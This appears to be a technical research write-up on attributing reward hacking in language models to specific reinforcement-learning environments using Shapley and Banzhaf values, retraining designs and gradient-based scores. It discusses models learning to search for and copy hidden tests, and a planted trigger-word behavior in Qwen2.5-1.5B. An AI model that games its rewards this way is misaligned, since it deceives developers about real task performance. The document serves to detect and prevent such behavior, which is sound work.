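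*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* derives a similar pattern for datasets. It assumes that utility depends smoothly on the composition of the pooled data but not on its amount. To a first approximation, adding a dataset of nᵢ examples to a pool of n_S examples then changes the utility in proportion to nᵢ/(n_S + nᵢ). For equally weighted environments, this fraction is 1/6 when five others are present and 1/10 when nine are.

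Dilution can therefore make random subsets even more efficient. If an environment has a 2-point effect in the full mix and a 4-point Banzhaf value, detecting its effect takes 49 runs instead of 196. But the Banzhaf value then overstates how much cheating would fall if the developer removed the environment from production.

A developer who wants to predict the result of dropping an environment should treat the freed steps as the company would in production. If the goal is to find the cause of a habit, the results are easier to interpret when each environment's steps are fixed. Mixes with half the environments then take half as long to train, so 196 of them use about as much compute as 98 full runs. However, a short run may end before a late-developing behavior appears. The developer could also replace the dropped environment's problems with ones from an environment believed to be harmless,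 which keeps both the total steps and the other environments' steps constant.

Environments sampled equally often may not contribute equally to training. Zeng and colleagues draw each problem from a randomly chosen environment, but their algorithm discards problems on which all rollouts earn the same reward, so an environment that is too easy or too hard contributes fewer updates. Each environment also supplies harder problems once the model solves at least 90% of those at the environment's current top level. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, these top levels ranged from 0 to 12. Under such rules, the problems an environment supplies can depend on which other environments are in the subset. Recording how many updates each environment contributes, and at what difficulty, would help explain unexpected values.

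### Subsets that never learn a necessary skill

A model that cannot use a file system cannot search it for hidden tests. If only one environment teaches this skill, about half of the random subsets will exclude that environment, and models trained on those subsets will have low cheating rates whatever other environments the subsets include.

Ghosh and Dutta (2026) faced a similar problem in *Action Shapley* when they valued training data for a world model, a learned simulator in which a reinforcement-learning agent practices. If an agent trained with a subset of the data failed at its task, they gave that subset no utility at all. Their algorithm starts with the largest subsets and moves to smaller ones until failures begin. In one case study on choosing a virtual machine's size, three of the five data points were "indispensable" and received no numerical value.

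Leaving out failures makes sense when the utility is the reward from a task the agent has to complete. It is riskier when the utility is a cheating rate, because a model that never learns to cheat is a valid outcome. Most of the discarded runs would also be ones without the environment that teaches the skill, so runs with that environment would be overrepresented in the remaining sample.

It is better for every run to include the environment that teaches the skill, or to start from a checkpoint that already has it. Suppose environment E raises the cheating rate by 10 points if the skill is present and has no effect otherwise. E's Banzhaf value is 5 points if the skill environment is a player and 10 points if the skill environment is always included. Always including it therefore cuts the number of runs needed to detect E's effect by three quarters, but the developer learns nothing about the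 skill environment's own contribution.

### Shared seeds and unequal noise

Using the same seed for two runs can make a comparison more precise, but only if their noise remains correlated. If the two scores have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed, while a correlation of 0.1 would save only 10%. Changing the environments changes the prompts from the first batch onward, which leads to different rollouts and different updates, so the runs are likely to diverge quickly. The measurements in the previous section showed little benefit from shared seeds even when the environments stayed the same. A subset and its complement have no environments in common, so sharing a seed between them is especially unlikely to help. Using one seed for all runs would be worse, because the resulting values might apply only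 to that seed.

Liang and colleagues used the same 12 seeds for every method in their main comparison. Three methods adjusted the mixture of math, logic and science during training. The 95% intervals for their differences from a fixed equal mixture all included zero and extended about 0.5 to 0.8 points on either side of the estimate. These widths imply that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.3 points. If the two runs in each pair were uncorrelated, individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 0.9 points, far below the 5 points assumed in the budgets above. The score was an average over 12 benchmarks, which probably removed much of the noise, so a cheating rate from a single test may vary much more.

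The noise may also depend on the subset, for example when each flawed environment increases the chance that a run discovers an exploit. The regression estimates remain correct on average, but the usual formula can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. Robust standard errors, which allow the noise to differ between runs, largely correct this if there are many more runs than environments. For planning, the developer should estimate σ from mixes like those in the experiment, not from the full mix.

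### Keeping most environments in the mix

Developers can also use a biased coin that includes each environment with a probability w above 0.5. This makes sense if the behavior requires a combination of environments, if small mixes fail to learn the tasks, or if each environment's effect in the production mix matters most. The regression then estimates weighted Banzhaf values, and the estimates are noisier for the same number of runs. The table gives the resulting budgets for ten environments with σ = 0.05.

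| w | Average number of environments in a run | Runs for a 2-point effect | Runs for a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 196 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 262 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 545 | 87 |

With w = 0.9, about 93% of the subsets contain at least eight of the ten environments. The estimates then apply to mixes close to the production mix and require about half as many runs as one-at-a-time removal with equal groups. w = 0.75 is still reasonable for a suspected joint effect of unknown size, unless the environments are redundant.

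Another way to stay close to the production mix is to change the environments' shares without removing any, as researchers already do with pretraining data. *Domain2Vec* (2025) describes an earlier method, RegMix, which first used linear regression to predict a model's loss from the share of each data source, then replaced the regression with a more flexible model. *Domain2Vec* itself trained 10,500 small language models on random mixtures, and the resulting predictions ranked new mixtures with a Spearman correlation above 0.9.

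For reinforcement learning, each run could randomly set each environment's weight to either half or one and a half times its usual value. The two weights differ by the environment's usual weight, which is about the same change as removing the environment from the full mix. If an environment's effect is proportional to its share of the mix, this design measures roughly the full-mix effect with about 196 runs. It would miss the effect of an environment from which the model learns an exploit equally well at either weight.

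### Experiments on sets of environments

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no Shapley or Banzhaf values with reinforcement-learning environments as players. Researchers have used Shapley values in reinforcement learning, but with other players. In *ReShap* (2026), the players are the features of the state that a policy observes. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes work that divides credit among cooperating agents. Ghosh and Dutta come closest because their utility is a trained agent's reward, but their players are 5 to 15 recorded data series.

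Zeng and colleagues varied the set of environments by training four language models on nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Accuracy rose with the size of the collection for all four models.

Nested collections can't show which environments were responsible. The step from 4 to 16 environments adds 12 at once, and the next step adds another 240. Because the 12 are either all present or all absent, the scores can't separate their effects. The design is like a single pass of permutation sampling in which most players are added in large groups. Nesting suits the question Zeng and colleagues asked, which was whether more environments help. To value the environments, they could have used the same 16 runs on balanced subsets of ten groups with a single model. If the effects were additive, each group's effect would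 then have had a standard error of half the standard deviation between seeds.

Adding environments can lower a model's performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained models that process images on up to 200 environments with a fixed compute budget. Performance rose and fell as they added environments. For the smaller of their two models, training on all 200 lowered the average score on unfamiliar multi-turn tasks from 9.5 to 8.3. The environments' Shapley values for that score would therefore sum to a negative number. Training on 30 environments selected for varied skills, little overlap and few conflicts between their updates raised the score to 12.2, while training on a random set of 30 lowered it to 7.1.

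Conflicts between environments may explain part of the difference from Zeng and colleagues' result. Zhu and colleagues found that training on a mix of environments instead of each one separately reduced average performance by 10.7% with images, but by only 1.3% when they converted the images to text. An environment's value may therefore depend on how its observations are presented as well as on its tasks.

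Training on each environment by itself would also take little compute, but it can give misleading results. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, found that reinforcement learning on one domain could reduce performance in others, while a mix produced steady gains across domains. The mix did at least as well on later tests despite lower rewards during training, so training reward would have been a poor utility. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), adding puzzles to math training raised the math score from 47.48 to 49.72, while adding code left it nearly unchanged at 47.22. Puzzle scores were highest after training on puzzles alone, so the same data can have a positive value for one measure and a negative value for another.

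Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out experiment in *LatentGym* with four text-based game environments. In each environment, a model plays ten rounds that share a hidden rule, such as a small set of numbers that contains every answer. They trained one model on all four environments. For each environment, they also trained a model on the other three and tested it on the one left out. Each score is the total reward over ten rounds.

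| Environment left out | Before training | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Difference from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 | 4.35 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 | 2.90 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 | 3.74 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 | 4.70 |

Each difference is a leave-one-out value, but the utility changes each time because it is performance on the omitted game. The values show that training on a game helps a model play that game, but not which game contributes most to a common measure. Testing all five models on all four games would give comparable values without further training. Mittal and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether a learned strategy carries over to a new game, and the relevant comparison for that is with the model before training.

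### Shapley values for pretraining languages

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, computed exact Shapley values for pretraining data by full retraining. They treated seven languages as players and trained a small model on each of the 127 possible combinations. The utility was the reduction in test loss for a given language, so each training language had a separate value for every language tested. Each language had a fixed amount of data, so removing one did not give the others more. They point out that a useless language then has a marginal contribution of zero, whereas its contribution could be negative if the languages competed for a shared budget.

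The same 127 models would be enough to compute Banzhaf values. If seed noise were independent across combinations and equally large for each, the Banzhaf values would contain about 40% less noise than the Shapley values. With ten players instead of seven, the exact calculation would take 1,023 models, about as many runs as one-at-a-time removal needs to detect a 2-point effect with σ = 0.05.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether values from a small model apply to a larger one. For six languages, they compared normalized Shapley values estimated with models of 50 million and 243 million parameters. The correlation was 0.999, or 0.989 after excluding each language's effect on itself. If environments behaved similarly, a developer could do the 196 runs on a small model and use the results for a large one. Whether the results would carry over is less certain for reward hacking, because a small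 model may never discover an exploit that a larger one finds easily.

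## Tracing a behavior within one run, or across a distribution of runs

Training on random subsets shows which environments tend to cause a behavior across many training runs. A developer who has just found a cheating model may instead want to know which environment taught that particular model to cheat. The answers can differ because the exploits a model finds during a run depend on chance.

Suppose a run finds an exploit in environment E 30% of the time and, independently, finds the same exploit in environment F 10% of the time. A model that finds the exploit in either environment goes on to cheat, so 37% of runs produce a cheating model. If the utility is the probability of cheating, the Banzhaf value is 0.285 for E and 0.085 for F. (With two players, the Shapley values are the same.) Of the cheating models, 73% found the exploit only in E, 8% found it in both, and 19% found it only in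 F. E played no part in the cheating of that last group, despite having a much higher value than F.

The values are still the right guide to the next run, since removing E would cut the chance of a cheating model from 37% to 10%. But they aren't specific to the model at hand. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, point out that values from retraining describe the training procedure, so they are the same for every model it could produce. Retraining once more without E wouldn't show what made this model cheat either. If the new model cheats, F can cause cheating, but F may have played no part in the original run. To find out what happened in that run, the developer needs records of it, such as saved checkpoints, rollouts and gradients.

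### Scoring data during the run

Wang and colleagues designed In-Run Data Shapley for this purpose. It treats each training step as a small game whose players are the examples in that step's batch. The utility of a subset is the drop in loss on a chosen validation example if only that subset had contributed to the step. For a small step, this drop is nearly a sum of separate effects, and the value of example z over the whole run is

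φ(z) = Σ ηₜ · [gₜ(z) · gₜ(v)]

The sum runs over the steps t that used z, and ηₜ is the learning rate. The gradients gₜ(z) and gₜ(v) are the directions of parameter change that raise the loss fastest on z and on the validation example v. Their dot product is positive if training on z also lowers the loss on v. To trace cheating, a developer could use a transcript of the cheating as v.

The choice between semivalues doesn't matter here, because they all give the same values when effects add up. Wang and colleagues also derive a more accurate version that includes interactions between pairs of examples in a batch. Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal in that version too, because both split each pairwise interaction evenly between the two examples. The method also has no seed noise, since it takes the batches and other random choices of the actual run as given.

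The simpler version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the version with interactions takes about twice as long. Wang and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, a small language model, with text from the Pile, a public collection. The version with interactions gave about 16% of the texts negative values. When they removed these texts and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

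An important limitation for tracing a habit is that the method gives an example no credit for making later learning possible, because each small game starts from the parameters the run actually reached. If one environment teaches a model to search for hidden tests and another rewards copying them, the second could get nearly all the credit, even though retraining without the first might have prevented the cheating entirely.

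The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates using running averages of past gradients. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a version for Adam and reported a correlation above 0.99 with measured changes in utility, compared with 0.74 for the original formula. They also reported a figure of 0.11 for the original formula's agreement with true contributions under Adam.

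Their evidence that the optimizer changes the values themselves is weaker. They estimated Shapley values by retraining with each optimizer and found a correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets. Noise alone could produce a correlation that low, since Wang and Jia's Shapley rankings agreed no better across training seeds.

### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, each rollout also affects which data the model collects later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this complication by analyzing proximal policy optimization (PPO) one round at a time. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the model on it. The data are fixed within a round, so the method can score each recorded action by a dot product of gradients, much as in In-Run Data Shapley. The score estimates the recorded action's influence on either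 the probability of a particular action or a stand-in for the total reward.

Hu and colleagues tested the scores on six navigation, driving and control tasks. The most harmful records tended to be ones where the algorithm had wrongly estimated how good an action was. Discarding harmful records before each update let the model match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while discarding records at random made training worse. When they trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic language, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, so a developer can't use them to work out what would have happened without a given record.

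Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, apply a similar score to whole responses from language models. They compare each response's gradient with the average gradient on a validation set of worked solutions, discard responses with negative scores and give more weight to those with high ones. They tested the method on math, physics and social reasoning problems, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. However, the standard errors come from five runs of each trained model. These appear to be repeated tests of the same model, so the standard errors would not include differences between training seeds.

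Their analysis of the discarded responses is more relevant to cheating. Among responses with correct answers, those with negative scores more often had flawed, nonsensical or missing steps. Sound and unsound reasoning earned the same reward, so the scores provided information about the reasoning that the reward did not. This depended on having good solutions to compare with, and some responses with positive scores had the same flaws.

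*RL-IF* follows an effect into later rounds. It asks how the final model would differ if one sample had been missing from one update, and tracks the resulting shift Δ in the model's parameters:

Δ after an update = A · Δ before the update + B · Δ at the start of the round

The matrix A describes how a shift in the model carries over when it trains on the same data. B describes the further change from collecting different data with the shifted model. B does not apply in the round where the sample is removed, because that round's data already exist. Following a sample's effects over more rounds can change whether it looks helpful or harmful. In a simulated spacecraft landing, some samples looked harmful within their own round but helped over several rounds.

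*RL-IF* checked the estimates against its retraining results for two simulated robots. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, versus 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores how effects carry over. Leaving out B made almost no difference, but training lasted only two rounds, so the changed model had only one chance to collect new data. B could matter much more if a model finds an exploit and repeats it over hundreds of rounds.

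### Replaying a log or gathering new data

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened without an experience. One, called replay, removes the experience's effect on the learner, then trains the learner on the same later data as before. The other lets the changed learner gather new data. The two are equivalent for a fixed dataset but can differ greatly in reinforcement learning.

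Rege illustrates this with a two-step bandit, a learner that chooses between two options in each of two rounds. One option is an exploit that always earns a reward of 1, and the other is an honest attempt at a task that is too hard and always earns 0. The learner starts with a 50% chance of choosing the exploit. Under Rege's update rule with a learning rate of 1, a rewarded choice raises the log-odds of that option by 1 divided by its current probability. If the learner chooses the exploit in the first round, the exploit's log-odds rise from 0 to 2, and the chance of choosing it in the second round rises to 88%.

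Now suppose the learner sees the first reward but doesn't update on it. The table shows its chance of choosing the exploit after the second round.

| | Chance of exploit in round 2 | Final chance, exploit in round 2 | Final chance, honest attempt in round 2 | Average final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the first update | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Without it, replay | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
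| Without it, new data | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first update raised the learner's final chance of choosing the exploit by 0.26, but replay gives an increase of only 0.11. The other 0.15 comes from the learner trying the exploit more often in the second round and being rewarded again. Replay leaves this out because it keeps the second-round chance at 88%, even though the learner would choose the exploit only half the time without the first update.

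Rege proves that more replay cannot fix this in general. A developer could know the probability of every possible continuation, replay the changed learner through all of them, and still be unable to determine the true effect without knowing how those probabilities would change. For example, an environment might supply harder problems as the model improves. A developer who doesn't know that rule can't tell from the logs which problems a weaker model would have received.

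An exception is when the learner affects future data only through its own actions and the developer can calculate the probability of each action. The developer can then reweight the original continuations to match the changed learner. In the bandit, continuations with the exploit get a weight of 0.50/0.88. But this requires the distribution of continuations, and a single training run supplies only one continuation. The weights also multiply over all later actions, so they can become extreme when the run is long.

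The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege shows that replay can mark an experience as harmful even when the experience helps the learner by leading it to gather better data. The gap is small when the learning rate is low and no action is close to certain or impossible, which may be why B mattered little in *RL-IF*. A rare exploit violates that condition because the model almost never tries it at first.

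### A planted behavior with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient scores can identify a cause the experimenter already knows. The test, called BehaviorTrace, plants a behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model should reply with "QZXBT" when a prompt contains the made-up word "frobnitz".

Training began with 200 supervised steps on ten examples of the habit, to give reinforcement learning a starting point. It continued with 1,000 steps of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. During the first 200 of these steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

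Nautiyal repeated the training with three seeds and measured how often the habit appeared on 20 new prompts containing the trigger. The final rates were 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. A rate of 0.4 on 20 prompts has a standard error of about 0.11, so test noise alone is unlikely to explain the spread.

The gradient scores seemed successful at first. Nautiyal took the top-scoring rollouts, as many as had received the bonus, and counted how many were correct. A control ranked rollouts only by gradient size, with no information about the habit.

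| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the habit | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, and the bonus made rewards differ within groups. Steps with a bonus therefore had larger gradients regardless of what the model was learning. Among the steps that had a training signal, every method did about as well as chance. This was almost unavoidable, because the scores used one gradient per step, shared by all its rollouts. If a developer added up such scores by environment, an environment with more varied rewards could rank highest whether or not it produced the habit.

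Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, using fresh responses from a checkpoint at step 100, and measured how often a score ranked a response with the habit above a response to the same prompt without it, where 0.5 is chance. Before any correction, the probability the model assigned to its own response predicted the habit at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for that probability, the direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and its size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Only the size was informative on seed 0, only the direction on seed 1, and both on seed 2.

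Even for one trained model, the result changed with the set of responses used. With a new set from the seed 1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and its confidence interval included chance. A developer with one model and one set of responses could have reached either conclusion.

On all three seeds, the gradient of the trigger tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295) with a target built from places where "QZXBT" occurred in real responses. When the target placed the word at the start of an artificial reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, at least for a single-word habit.

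Retraining gave a clearer answer. In a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and trained again. The habit fell on all three seeds, by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, while removing an equal number of other rollouts changed nothing. However, the drop of 0.15 is only three prompts out of 20, and these runs predate the project's checks for faulty runs. The retraining also only tested rollouts that Nautiyal already suspected, which is easier than finding them. For environments, this suggests using gradient scores to pick likely causes and retraining to test them.

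### Keeping the noise in the answer

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat a training example's effect as a random variable instead of averaging away the randomness of training. Training with the example gives one distribution of models, training without it gives another, and the effect is the difference in loss between a model drawn from each. They call this Bayesian because the distribution of trained models stands in for a posterior, the range of models plausible given the data.

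Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers ten times with and ten times without each example, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. They then tested whether the example's average effect on each test image differed from zero. When the runs differed in initialization, the average p-value was 0.33 for 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. When only the order of the data varied, it was 0.025 for the digits and 0.49 for CIFAR-10. Most effects on CIFAR-10 were therefore indistinguishable from noise, although a few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect. They recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

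Even these p-values are probably too low. The published formula divides the variance by 2,500, the number of ways to pair 50 checkpoints with 50 others. Even if the checkpoints were independent, it should divide by 50, so the standard error is about seven times too small. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, which makes the problem worse. Correcting the error strengthens the finding that noise dominates, but some of the pairs that appear consistent might no longer do so.

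The study also found that a score can be steadier than the effect it is meant to estimate. On the digits, the average p-value was 0.003 for the cosine similarity between gradients and 0.33 for the effects measured by retraining. No approximate method's average scores correlated with the average effects from retraining.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the whole distribution of training outcomes depends on the data. Its method can find examples that greatly change this distribution even if they don't change its mean. The paper also shows that influence functions, a standard method that uses gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing an example, arise naturally from this approach.

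A change in the distribution can matter even if the mean stays the same, because a developer usually releases only one model. Suppose that without environment G, every run produces a model that cheats on 5% of tasks. With G, 95% of runs produce a model that cheats on 3%, and the other 5% produce one that cheats on 43%. The average is 5% either way. If this pattern holds in every mix, every semivalue of the average cheating rate is zero for G, even though G creates a one-in-twenty chance of a model that cheats on almost half its tasks.

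A semivalue can capture this with a different utility, such as the probability that training on S produces a model that cheats on more than 20% of tasks. G then has a value of 0.05. The same estimators work, and the developer only has to replace each run's cheating rate with 1 if it exceeds 20% and 0 otherwise. With random subsets, detecting G would take roughly 300 runs, assuming no other environment produces such models.

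The utility can also be the variance of the cheating rate between runs on the same subset, which G raises from 0 to 0.0076. A single run can't reveal this variance, so here the developer does need two seeds per subset. Half the squared difference between the two measured cheating rates equals the variance on average (including any test noise), and the usual estimators can treat it as the subset's score. Comparing the variance across all runs with G with the variance across all runs without G would also count differences between subsets. In this example, only about one pair in ten would contain one ordinary model and one that cheats heavily, so most pairs wouldn't reveal the variance. The variance also rises when an environment occasionally makes a model unusually honest, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the environment is dangerous.
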